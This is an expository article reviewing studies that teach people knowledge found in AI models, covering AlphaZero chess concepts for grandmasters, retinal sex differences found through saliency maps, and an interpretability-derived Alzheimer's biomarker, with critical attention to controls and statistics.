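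The novelty score shows that an idea fits AlphaZero's games better than people's games, but grandmasters may know ideas that they rarely get to play. The students' results are also ambiguous, because those that studied a concept's positions improved more than the comparison students even on random positions. The concept positions may have been good chess lessons regardless of the idea they had in common.

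### Testing four grandmasters

The four grandmasters in the study all held or had held world championship titles. Each tried to find the best move in puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random.

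| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. Players conventionally value a queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together, so most would not consider this exchange.

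All four players improved, but by only one to five puzzles each. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles give a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.32. The gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

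The larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters who took both tests without studying AlphaZero's continuations in between. The first test may have taught the players to expect strange moves, which alone could have improved their scores on the second. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. A control group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the comparison students did. Recruiting a second group would be difficult because so few people play at this level, and the paper describes its result as a proof of concept.

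The concept also applied in every final puzzle. A player who had learned to look for surprising sacrifices might do well on these puzzles and then make unsound sacrifices in real games. Including positions where the ordinary move was best would have tested for this. *Transferable XAI* (2026) describes the more general risk that people can misunderstand a new AI system by applying earlier explanations too broadly.

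### Seeing sex differences in the retina

Ophthalmologists can't normally tell a person's sex from a photograph of a healthy retina, but neural networks can. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to identify the features the networks use and teach people to recognize them.

They trained a network on several thousand retinal photographs. Its AUC, the probability that it picks the man's retina from a pair of one man's and one woman's, was 0.73 on new photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on new ones from a public collection.

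Saliency maps highlighted mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers also used feature visualisation to alter real photographs until the network classified them more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges.

These methods have serious faults. The saliency maps even combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, which gives almost the same picture when a network's weights are random. But Delavari and colleagues used the pictures only to suggest hypotheses, which they then tested by measuring photographs that the network had never seen. They wrote down 14 possible differences, such as that men's vessels have more branches. Nine showed up in a first set of 100 photographs, and five of those showed up again in a second set of 400:

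- men's vessels had more branches;
- they had more branching points;
- they were longer in total;
- they covered more of the upper outer part of the retina;
- the area around the optic disc was darker in men.

The differences are small. In the second set, men's retinas had 351 branches on average and women's had 335, while counts within each sex typically varied by about 60. If the counts follow bell curves, choosing the retina with more branches from a pair of one man's and one woman's would identify the man's only about 58% of the time.

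Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs then took a test with 100 pairs. They next trained for about 15 minutes, watching a short presentation on the differences and practising on 50 pairs, with the correct answer shown after each one. After training, they took another test of 100 pairs without feedback.

| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
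|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| People with no experience | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at about the level of guessing and ended well above it. With 57 participants, this is much stronger evidence of learning than the chess study. But every participant received both the presentation and the practice, so the study can't show which of them helped. People might have learned just as much from 50 labelled pairs without any explanation from the network. An experiment in which one group only practised would test this.

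Delavari and colleagues suggest that their participants may have learned everything the researchers got from the network, since they ended up about as accurate as it was. That comparison is reasonable for their own network, but networks trained on larger datasets are much more accurate. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that reached an AUC of 0.93 after training on about 85,000 photographs. Another, which Delavari and colleagues cite, used about 1.8 million and reached 0.97. People have therefore not yet been taught most of what the best networks can detect in these photographs.

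### Biomarkers from scientific models

The patient's sex served here as a test case, since it is easy to find out without a photograph of the retina. The same approach could be more useful for finding biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports an attempt to do this with the biotechnology company Prima Mente.

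Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with seven billion weights, on data about human DNA, including fragments that circulate in the blood. It then used Pleiades to build a classifier that predicts from these fragments whether someone has Alzheimer's disease. The classifier's data came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a chemical modification of DNA. Probes showed that Pleiades encoded both the methylation and the length of a DNA fragment, but couldn't show which of them the classifier used. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and traced which features affected the prediction most. Nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length, accounted for most of the classifier's performance.

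To check this lead, they built a much simpler classifier that didn't use Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of DNA. From these 2,478 measurements, they kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the training data. They tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study, and did the same with other types of measurement.

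| What the simple classifier used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated share of fragments from each cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The 25 people differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, which makes this a better test than holding back some of the Oxford data. But the sample is tiny, and the confidence interval for fragment length runs from slightly better than guessing to nearly perfect and overlaps the interval for methylation. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, warn that machine learning tends to find patterns that fit a small group of patients but don't generalise. Choosing 11 measurements from 2,478 with data on 81 people clearly risks this.

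The people who ran the test weren't independent either. Goodfire says its scientists worked inside Prima Mente's team. In its report, Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way and acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how people collected the data rather than the disease. The classifier also failed on people with Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.51. The researchers think this may mean it is specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that doesn't work on samples from a new source could give the same result.

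Other candidates are at an even earlier stage. Ipek Oruç, who led the retinal study, later examined networks trained on photographs of people with diabetic eye disease. The saliency maps suggested that women might be at greater risk of swelling in the centre of the retina, and men of a severe form in which new blood vessels grow. She says in the Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* that the hypothesis still needs validation. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, by Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, reviews another approach, in which a program flags unusual areas of retinal images. This approach can recover signs that doctors already know, but the review describes finding new ones as a future possibility.

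A model may also lack the knowledge that scientists hope to extract. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined two models trained on gene activity in single cells. The models' features reflected which genes work together, but contained very little about which genes control others. Even with data from several tissues, the test found signs of such control for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. If two genes are usually active together, a model can predict one from the other without representing whether either causes the other's activity.

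A plausible biological explanation still needs to be tested in a clinical trial. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides of the explainability debate, including the example of radical mastectomy. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false, even though it was easy to understand.

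### Rules and examples

The retinal study gave people one-sentence rules, such as that the area around the optic disc is darker in men. Such rules are easy to teach, and other researchers can test them by measurement. Delavari and colleagues compare their result with an experiment by Biederman and Shiffrar on sorting day-old chicks by sex, a task that professionals take years to master. Biederman and Shiffrar identified a simple visual difference, and novices who had it explained to them quickly did about as well as the professionals. Finding the rule may have been harder than learning to apply it. This would also explain why ophthalmologists had no advantage over people who had never examined a retina.

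In the chess study, Schut and colleagues had no rule to teach the grandmasters. They describe one concept as roughly moving pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label would oversimplify it. They also linked the new concepts to familiar ones in a graph. The concept behind the bishop move, for instance, was connected to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but so are many ordinary plans. The grandmasters had to learn from examples, much as people learn to recognise a composer's style without being able to define it. Chess players already train this way, so the method suited them, but it might not suit beginners.

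Examples can convey patterns that nobody has managed to describe, but a learner may pick up the wrong pattern without anyone noticing. If all the images of male retinas in a training set came from one camera, people could learn to recognise the camera. Someone with a written rule about blood vessels would at least know what to look for.

Language models might turn some of these skills into written guidance. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) uses language models to write down what expert tutors know but don't usually put into words. Novice tutors then read randomly assigned versions of this guidance and respond to students' mistakes. The study concerns human experts' knowledge rather than a model's, but it uses random assignment, which the chess and retinal studies lacked. The same design could compare grandmasters who received only AlphaZero's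 moves with others who also received a written description of the concept.

### Whether a skilled person understands the model

Someone can learn a skill from a model without learning how the model works. The participants in the retinal study learned facts about eyes. Measurements confirmed that these facts were true of the eyes in the photographs, but not that the network relied on them. To test that, researchers could darken the area around the optic disc in a photograph and see whether the network's answer moved towards "male".

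Networks may also use features that people are not taught. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, the network's accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision. This suggests that the network used the fovea, although disease could have lowered accuracy in other ways. Delavari and colleagues tested two hypotheses about the fovea and the area around it, but neither was among the five that held up, so people could improve without learning this possible cue.

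A better test of understanding would ask people to predict the network's mistakes. If a person is right on 66% of pairs and the network on 73%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they would give the same answer on about 57% of pairs, including those they both get wrong. Much higher agreement could mean that they use the same cues, or only that some pairs are hard for everyone. Researchers could tell which by comparing trained people with others who reached the same accuracy without the network's help.

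The chess puzzles came closer to such a test, because a move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. After studying, the grandmasters matched its move in almost half of the new positions. But two players can choose the same move for different reasons, and AlphaZero's move depends on a search that no person could reproduce in full.

Learning by example could even weaken accountability. A bank could train its loan officers on thousands of a model's decisions until they usually agreed with it. But if the officers couldn't explain what they had learned, a rejected applicant would still not get a reason they could dispute.
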